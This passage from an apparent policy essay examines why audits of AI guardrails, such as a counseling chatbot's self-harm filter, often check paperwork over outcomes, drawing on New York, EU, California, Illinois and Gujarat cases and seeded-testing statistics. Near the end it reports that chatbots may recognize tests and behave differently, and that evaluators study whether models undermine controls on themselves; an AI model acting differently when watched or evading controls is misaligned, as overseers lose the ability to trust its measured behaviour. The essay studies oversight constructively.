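The same could happen to the counseling firm. Suppose a user complains to a state agency, and an official asks what the firm does about suicide risk. The firm sends the vendor's name, a screenshot showing that the self-harm filter is on, and a copy of its policy. The official, who has 60 other complaints, replies that no further action is necessary. That would be complete deference, and nobody outside the firm and the agency would know about it.

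Some supervision is confidential. American bank examiners, for instance, don't publish their reports on individual banks, so outsiders can't tell whether they accept a bank's chatbot filter just because it exists or ask for its miss rate. Settlements leave a different gap in the evidence, because a filter can reduce what a company pays without any authority examining it. A lawyer may advise a family to take less money because the company could show its safeguards to a judge.

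Krieger and colleagues could study why employers won because judges had to explain their decisions in writing. An agency that drops an inquiry often explains nothing, so the published record is much better at showing when authorities refuse to accept a product than when they accept one. It suggests that some regulators, such as California's privacy agency, don't treat buying a product as enough when they have evidence of a failure. How they respond when nobody has measured the product's performance is still unknown. Agencies could change that by publishing their reasons for closing a case, with the company's name removed, and stating whether anyone tested the safeguard.

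## How audits can certify the paperwork

An official too busy to test the counseling app's filter could ask the firm for an independent audit instead. That would help if the auditor measured how many at-risk users the filter misses. But an auditor can confirm that the firm has a filter, a policy and complete logs, and sign a report without learning whether any of it protects users.

An outcome audit measures what a deployed system does and what harm gets through. A controls audit checks whether the required policies, processes and tools exist and whether people follow them. It can reveal decoupling, but a firm that follows a useless procedure will usually pass.

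### Why auditors check controls

When accounting firms first audited large social networks under EU law, they followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of anything other than past financial results. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways of gathering evidence under the standard: inspecting records, watching a procedure, questioning people, getting confirmation from outsiders, and repeating a procedure independently.

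An auditor could probably do all five steps at the counseling firm in a day or two. She could inspect the filter's settings, watch an employee review a flagged conversation, ask the manager who covers the night shift, have the vendor confirm the firm's subscription, and send the filter a message it ought to flag. Each step would give her evidence for her file, but none would measure the filter's miss rate, so a filter that misses 40 of every 100 risky conversations could pass.

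These techniques come from financial auditing, where they make sense because an approval step that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone changes it. AI systems change more often. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the app's recommendation systems to confirm that users' choices had worked properly throughout the period. At the counseling firm, the vendor could update the classifier a week after the auditor left.

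In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes a similar problem in many other fields. He traces the spread of audits into medicine, teaching and environmental protection to political demands for accountability, and argues that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver. Organizations' internal control systems have taken on a public role, and organizations have formalized their performance so that auditors can check it. For example, an auditor can easily check whether an employee closed each flag within an hour, but not whether the employee was kind to a person in despair.

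In the later article *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power asks why auditing keeps expanding despite criticism from academics and practitioners. Part of Power's answer is that keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it. A reviewer at the counseling firm who has to record every closed flag may come to think of closing flags as the job. The article offers a theory of how this happens and does not measure how often audits go wrong.

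The problem is worse because the company usually chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope and pays for the audit. The counseling firm could add "independently audited" to its safety page, next to the sentence about its self-harm filter, and a judge could accept the audit instead of asking how well the filter works.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an audit that does measure a result. Employers may not use certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit and notice to candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios every year, and the employer must post a summary online.

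An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. But the city law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.30 complies as long as it publishes the number.

A ratio should be harder than a policy to turn into an empty symbol, because a ratio can show a bad result. But employers had a lot of control over whether anyone saw it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers, and only 11 employers had posted both.

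The other 380 employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

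The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Yet people in the audit industry told interviewers for a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several audit providers said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a motive to withhold a bad result, because it is useful evidence for anyone who sues them for discrimination, while the city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but their data fit that explanation. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect.

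Employers and auditors also had choices about the numbers. City rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, and the published audits omitted about a fifth of the ratios for this reason. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an audit can also exclude data from particular periods if it discloses the choice, and the rules largely let the auditor decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

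The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

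Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it made little use of either. Its reviewers seem to have been too ready to accept audits based on their appearance. Judges deferred to grievance procedures in a similar way, though here officials were deferring to an auditor's document.

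The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including more thorough reviews and demonstrations of the software. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

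Companies can now automate the audit itself. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit company, Eticas.ai, built to streamline compliance with the New York law. Automation could let employers test more often, but it can't make them decide that the law applies to them or post the results.

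### Who set the benchmarks for Facebook

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the act. This seems broader than a controls audit. Nineteen companies published the first reports at the end of 2024.

Many of the act's duties are vague, so the auditor needs a benchmark for each one. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, copied the act's text as its criteria and added "management's definition" where Facebook's owner, Meta, had one. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and in its report EY made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no instance in which EY rejected one of Meta's definitions.

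Some of these definitions favored the company. The act requires platforms to take action against users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook's lowest threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour geographic block. The act also requires platforms to decide users' complaints without undue delay, and Facebook allowed itself 72 hours. That may be reasonable, but an auditor can't tell by checking only whether Facebook met its own deadline.

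In Edelman's account, employers' ideas about fair treatment took decades to reach judges' opinions. Here the company wrote its own interpretation of the law, and the auditor used it within the same report. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the act themselves, even if they sometimes disagree, because otherwise they assess compliance with the platform's reading of the law.

Solarova and colleagues found the same problem when they compared the reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. The act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. In its audit of Meta, EY relied on the age the user had stated. Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors, which is stricter than the act requires, but a 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date would count as an adult.

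TikTok's audit tested something very like a guardrail product. The act bans targeting ads with sensitive data, such as a person's health or sexual orientation, and KPMG tested whether TikTok's moderation system automatically blocked ads that used forbidden keywords. This test can show that the keyword rule works, but not whether advertisers reached the same people by targeting their behavior, for example by choosing users who watch many videos about depression.

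Platforms also seem to have fared worse when their auditors admitted the limits of their checks. TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, said it could not verify something. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy", gave no accuracy figure, and reached a positive conclusion. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, which omit confidential annexes that may describe better tests.

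The auditors left out some of the most important questions. EY and KPMG gave no conclusion on several duties that the European Commission was already investigating, including Facebook's and TikTok's duty to assess the risks they pose to society. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the reports from all nineteen platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' disclosures about themselves.

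X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did better. It ran readability tests on X's terms of service and examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation. For the risk assessments, it reported seeing no evidence of a robust and effective process. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired a different auditor, BDO, instead of working toward FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but other auditors could easily conclude that a tough report would lose them a client.

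### California's changing definition

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors called independent verification organizations. Between the summer and September, legislators changed what an audit under SB 813 would examine.

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a July 1 hearing, describes two kinds of audit. In one, the auditor would check whether an AI system complied with state law. In the other, the auditor would apply an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum and achieve "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. A state commission would write the standards.

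CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the later versions of the bill. One version defined a minimum standard for how effectively the AI system operates and how well the company has designed and implemented its internal controls. The next version dropped the standards but still had auditors assess whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted law instead covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for its AI and needs in order to obey state law.

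If California law required the counseling app to protect users at risk of suicide, an auditor under the July text would have had to ask whether the app did so. Under the enacted text, she can examine the firm's filter, review procedure and logs instead. A good auditor would also test how many messages the filter misses, which the text allows because the filter is a system the firm has implemented for its AI. But an auditor who only confirms that the filter is on and that employees follow the procedure also seems to meet the definition.

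Drafts of SB 813 also differed in what a company could gain in court, as the table shows. Early drafts treated certification by private bodies as a safe harbor.

| Version | What the outside body examines | Effect if someone sues |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | Whether the AI meets the certifier's requirements | Affirmative defense for certified AI |
| Later early draft | The same | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
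| June 2026 | Whether the AI complies with state law or meets an advanced safety standard | No defense or presumption |
| Enacted | Internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

By the time legislators weakened the audit, they had already removed the main reward for passing it. This is much better than strong legal protection for passing a check on paperwork. In Edelman's terms, the final wording makes an audit relevant but forbids treating it as conclusive. Unlike California's employment rules on bias testing, it doesn't direct judges to consider the audit's quality, so a busy judge could still give a superficial audit a lot of weight.

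The law doesn't require any company to have an audit. An organization that wants the state's designation proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the state's Government Operations Agency decides whether it qualifies. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria. The audited company may pay the organization at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

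AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would impair their independence, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. They may not audit their own work, so a consultant who configured the counseling firm's filter could not later audit it. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company on the matter under review.

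Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

The auditor's report must describe its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access or evidence. This could be the law's most useful requirement, because it makes the auditor write down that nobody measured the miss rate. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The public will more often see the registration number that must appear on the auditor's advertisements. The registry has to state that registration isn't an endorsement by the state, but people may not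 see that statement.

### What Illinois auditors must examine

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, enacted in 2026 as SB 315, requires audits only for companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The counseling firm is far too small to be covered, though the company that supplies its chatbot's model might be. The law takes effect on January 1, 2028.

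According to the law firm Cooley, the independent auditor must evaluate each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assess its internal controls and governance, identify material deviations from the law, and recommend improvements where appropriate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. In New York, an employer could avoid publishing by deciding that its tool was out of scope. An Illinois developer has less room to do this, because revenue and computing power are easier to verify than how much a hiring manager relies on a score.

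What the auditor checks depends heavily on a document the developer writes. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains how it will reduce that risk. An auditor can test a promise that a new model will refuse at least 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, but if the developer promises "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has to judge what is appropriate or accept the developer's view, as EY did with Facebook's definitions.

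Cooley expects these audits to include verifying whether measures against risk work. That would go further than checking internal controls, and the duty to evaluate compliance with the whole act gives auditors grounds to do it. Experience in Europe suggests that only some auditors will, since EU law also required auditors to assess compliance and most relied mainly on documents.

### What a controls audit is good for

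Defenders of controls audits can reply that these audits are a cheap way to catch neglect. At the counseling firm, an auditor could find within an hour that the filter was set to detect messages without acting on them, or that nobody had opened the logs since March. It makes little sense to pay for 1,000 carefully written test messages before finding out whether the filter is on. The California retailer would have benefited from even a basic check during the 40 days its cookie panel was broken.

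Despite their weaknesses, the European audits also found real failings. KPMG, which carried out some of them, reports that 18 of the 19 companies received either an adverse opinion, meaning the auditor concluded that the company had fallen short, or a qualified one, meaning the auditor had reservations. That count doesn't separate serious failings from minor ones, but it is evidence against the idea that auditors simply approve whatever a client shows them. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says* that a European Commission official called the first round largely a success and said many companies were already correcting themselves. Even Holznagel values the reports for revealing definitions such as Facebook's seven violations, which outsiders can now criticize.

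The results of an outcome audit can also go out of date, and a controls audit can help with this. If a firm changes its model in August and nobody notices, a good miss rate in June is little evidence of how the filter performs in November. A controls auditor can check whether a named person has to approve such changes and test the filter again afterward. In the study of diversity programs, making someone responsible was associated with better results, and a controls audit can establish whether anyone is responsible.

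This is a strong case for controls audits as a first layer, and a small firm may reasonably start there. But these audits are best at catching careless firms. If the counseling firm is diligent but its filter is poor, it will still get a clean audit report, and its managers and any official who asks will have one more reason not to look for the users the filter misses.

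## Audit designs that test effects instead of features

An auditor can discover that a diligent firm has a poor filter only by testing the filter with messages like those of people in danger and counting the ones it misses. She also has to be willing to report poor results about the company that hired her. An experiment on audits of factory pollution in India tested what makes auditors willing to report such results.

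### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the system was strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but an audit with all the required measurements cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

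Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. For two years, they moved a random half of the 473 plants that had to file audits in two industrial regions to a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

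Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit and 73 percent as just below it. The colleges found that 59 percent were over it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore seems to have come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

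The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which left other plants little reason to improve even when their audits were honest. The regulator cut off a plant's utilities or warned of closure in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

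The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on auditors' honesty, because it depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment also can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

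Plants could still game the new system. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on those days. The colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, roughly as many as under the old system. Similarly, most employers in New York City posted no bias audit.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditor and plants pay a fixed price, so a company can fund its audit without choosing who does it. A state could do the same for mental health chatbots by charging every operator a set fee, assigning auditors at random, and having a second team repeat one in five audits. Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder. With only three firms on the list, each would soon know all the companies it might audit again.

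### Testing the app that users get

Even an honest auditor can test the wrong thing if she uses a demonstration copy at an agreed hour, because the firm can put the filter on its strict setting for her and on the looser one for its users. She should instead open ordinary accounts on the live app and plant scripted conversations among the real ones at times the staff don't know, including the middle of the night. One such seeded test can check the classifier, the threshold, the crisis banner and the night reviewer together.

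The scripts should be new to the vendor, since a filter may do well on messages its developers used to train or adjust it. They should include hints like the one about the sister's wedding, as well as slang, several languages, and conversations where the danger becomes clear only after several turns. The auditor also needs harmless messages that resemble the dangerous ones, such as those from a grieving brother or a bridesmaid with a scheduling conflict, because a filter that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test with only dangerous messages.

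Before the test, she has to write down what counts as a failure. For the counseling app, it might be any risky conversation in which the app never offers the user a way to reach a human. She should record separately whether the filter flagged the conversation, because Ash's chatbot gave crisis resources in most of the cases its filter missed. She can measure what the filter itself contributes by running the same scripts on a private copy of the app, once with the filter on and once with it off. If 240 of 300 users would get help without the filter and 285 with it, the filter helps 45 of them, but if the numbers are 285 and 286, the firm has paid for a filter that helps only one.

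Unannounced tests need one manager who knows about them and can stop them, because a fake emergency must not send an ambulance to a stranger or keep a reviewer from a real user. That manager could also warn the night shift that a test is coming. Such warnings would be less useful if a second team repeated some tests without telling the manager the exact dates.

The firm could try to recognize the auditor. A new account looks suspicious if its first message mentions suicide, and the firm could apply stricter settings to all new accounts. The auditor can reduce this risk by opening accounts months ahead and using them for ordinary conversations first.

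The chatbot itself may also recognize a test. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, counts this among the main limits of testing a finished model. Its work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior. An auditor can make her scripts more realistic, but she can't be sure that a chatbot that replies well in a test will reply well to a real user.

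### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a filter misses a share p of risky conversations, and the auditor tests it on n of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that it catches all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, she sets that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

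p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a miss, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent or higher, she would see no misses in 300 tests less than one time in 20. The table uses the exact formula, which gives slightly lower limits than 3/n when there are few tests.

| Tests, all passed | Miss rate is probably below | Chance that a filter missing 10% passes them all | Chance that a filter missing 1% passes them all |
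|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | practically zero | 5% |

A vendor who shows a buyer 20 catches has proved little, because a filter that misses one risky conversation in ten would catch all 20 about one time in eight. If the vendor can run five different demonstrations and show only the best, the chance of a perfect one rises to almost half. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and reporting every run.

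Most filters will miss at least one of 300 difficult cases, and requiring zero misses would be a harsh standard. Even a filter that misses only one case in 1,000 would fail it about a quarter of the time. Reporting the miss rate with its margin of error is usually more informative. If the counseling app's filter missed 30 of 300 cases, its true miss rate would probably be between 7 and 14 percent. That range is wide, but still narrow enough to distinguish the strict setting, which misses 10 percent, from the looser one, which misses 40 percent.

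The calculation fails if the tests aren't independent. If an auditor writes ten messages and has a language model rephrase each one 30 times, she has 300 cases, but a filter that misses one version of a message will probably miss most of the others. She therefore learns little more than she would from ten cases. The result also applies only to the kind of message she tested. A firm that chose the cases could get an accurate score of 99 percent on messages that state the danger outright and still not know how well the filter catches messages that only hint at it.

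### What logs and incident reports add

Real conversations would be the best test material, but a random sample contains too few risky ones. At the counseling app, where about one conversation in 1,000 shows a risk of self-harm, an auditor would have to read about 300,000 to collect 300 risky ones. Reading them would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

She can find them faster by concentrating on conversations that the filter nearly flagged. The threshold was 0.6 and the wedding message scored 0.4, so a sample of scores between 0.3 and 0.6 could include it. This method won't find many of the missed messages that the filter scored close to zero, which are its worst errors. A second classifier could find some of these, but it may miss others too.

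Seeded tests fill this gap because the auditor already knows which conversations are risky. But they don't measure how common each kind of risk is among real users. If her scripts are all about breakups and bereavement and the app's users are mostly worried about debt, the measured miss rate may be far from the real one. Logs can help her match the mix of topics in her scripts to what users talk about.

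Incident reports reveal dangers that neither the auditor nor the vendor thought of. A crisis line might report that several callers had used the app first, or a family might find a conversation on a phone. Each confirmed case can become a new test script, with the details changed to protect the person. Reports can't provide a miss rate, though, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. A firm could also keep the number of reports low by hiding the complaint form. An auditor can check for that by filing a few complaints and seeing what happens to them.

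### Keeping a result current

Even a carefully measured miss rate applies only to the system the auditor tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audits of the companies that build the most capable AI list the conditions each finding depends on, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its conditions no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, review the system again after a major change or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in settings.

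At the counseling firm, the auditor could record the filter's version, threshold and actions on the day of the test, and have software check the live settings against that record every hour. If someone raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, the published miss rate would no longer apply. Koch would also assign each control a named owner, so the auditor would know whom to ask about the change.

The vendor may replace the classifier without touching the firm's settings. To detect this, the software could send the filter the same 20 messages every morning and record their scores. If the wedding message scored 0.4 on Monday and 0.2 on Tuesday, something has changed, and the firm needs a new test. These 20 messages can't show whether the new classifier is better or worse overall, and a vendor that recognized them could keep their scores steady. The auditor should regularly replace some of them and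 vary the time they are sent.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Tests from outside can show how often an app fails, but not whether the staff knew about the failures or had planned to fix them. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An auditor needs access to records and employees to examine these procedures and controls. In 2026, two of the largest AI developers began giving outsiders more of this access. These arrangements cover the developers' own models, not purchased guardrails, but they show what terms an auditor can get from a company willing to grant access.

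METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's work under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may be tempted to write a milder review.

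The newer terms are better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

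Redaction does less damage if readers know where it happened. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing this disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than a promise to be independent.

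OpenAI has narrower arrangements with more organizations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people with limited access investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

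OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also argues that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but welcomes it because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible.

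Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The counseling firm's auditor should insist on the same right, so that if the firm refuses to show her the history of its settings, she can tell readers that it refused.

Neither company has its evaluators assigned at random. The consulting firm Accenture will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The experience in Gujarat suggests that having the company pay its evaluators is a serious weakness, although evaluators with a public reputation to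 protect may resist pressure better than the plants' auditors did.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 1 matches best practice when the proposal was made in January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader assessment of the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

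METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to level 2 than what it had for its earlier review of a single document. But an auditor with excellent access can still ask a poor question, so the level alone doesn't show whether the auditor measured anything useful. Brundage and colleagues would address this by having auditors define their own metrics. Facebook's auditor largely checked the ones the company preferred. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if companies followed its advice.

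A similar label would help people who read about the counseling app. A miss rate of 2 percent means little if the firm measured it on its own test cases, more if an outside auditor measured it on a demonstration copy, and much more if the auditor measured it on the live app without warning.

### What a result should be worth in court

Krieger and colleagues advise judges to examine the quality of an employer's procedures before inferring anything from their existence. They say judges should also give employees enough opportunity to gather evidence about how well those procedures work, and should be especially careful when an employer asks them to end a case without a trial.

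Employees' lawyers have to gather much of the evidence, since a judge can't examine what nobody presents. Krieger and colleagues suggest that lawyers find out how a procedure operated in other cases and whether anyone has shown that it prevents discrimination. In a lawsuit against the counseling firm, the family's lawyer would ask for every test of the filter, the history of its settings, and earlier complaints about missed warnings.

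This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow because, as Krieger and colleagues acknowledge, judges need time, motivation and information to correct a habit they often don't notice. A warning at a training day gives them no extra time and little information. A statute could help more by requiring any company that cites a guardrail in its defense to state the measured miss rate, the date of the test, and who chose the test cases.

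Krieger and colleagues also advise agencies not to recommend formal structures without using tangible measures to check that they work. Guidance that tells app operators to "use appropriate guardrails" would repeat the mistake unless it also gave them a test they could fail, by having them try the guardrails on new cases and report the results.

Legislators could also make legal credit expire. For example, if the counseling firm did well on an independent test, a law might presume for the next six months that it took reasonable care, but only for the version and settings the auditor tested. If the firm loosened the threshold in the second month, it would lose the presumption that day. This would prevent a firm from relying on an old certificate, but it could also discourage useful updates, because each one would end the protection. A short grace period with a quick retest would reduce that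 problem.

Credit could also increase as the audit result improves. If a firm gets full protection at a miss rate of 5 percent and none at 6 percent, its auditor will be under pressure to report 5 percent. In Gujarat under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit for much the same reason. It would be safer to give the judge the actual miss rate and let her weigh it. She should also see the false alarm rate, since a firm can lower its miss rate just by flagging more conversations. Graded credit would give a firm with a mediocre filter a reason to improve it, which most of Gujarat's moderately polluting plants seem to have lacked.

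### Cost, privacy and disputed cases

This testing costs money. Running 300 scripted conversations at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, and someone would also have to pay clinicians to write and check the scripts. Deng and colleagues want regulation to value substantive accountability over procedural compliance, but they also want rules that companies can implement. A firm with a dozen employees might reasonably start with 60 cases, as long as it claims only what 60 cases can support. A regulator could also spread the cost by maintaining a shared collection of scripts and auditing a random fifth of the apps each year.

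In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive". Nobody has made a similar estimate for chatbots. The cost of testing is easier to justify where failures can kill people than for an app that recommends recipes.

Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to seeded tests than to most audits, because the auditor writes the conversations herself. If she needs real logs, clinicians can read them with the names removed, and the public report can give only totals. Companies may worry that a report will help people evade their filters. That is a good reason to keep the exact threshold of a weapons filter secret, but publishing a miss rate reveals much less.

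Auditors who test a product uninvited also face legal risk, because the company could claim that their fake accounts break its terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided the auditors follow established practices. These would protect people who look for a filter's failures, rather than companies for having a filter.

It is harder to agree on what counts as harm. The colleges in Gujarat could measure particles in a chimney with standard equipment, but two clinicians may disagree about whether the wedding message shows a risk of suicide. The auditor can have both label every script independently before the test, then report the disputed cases separately. If the filter misses 3 percent of the clear cases and 35 percent of the disputed ones, the firm knows where the filter fails most often, and a judge can see how much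 of the result depends on opinion. The auditor still won't know whether a user who saw the crisis banner called the number or felt any better. Learning that would require following real users with their consent, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

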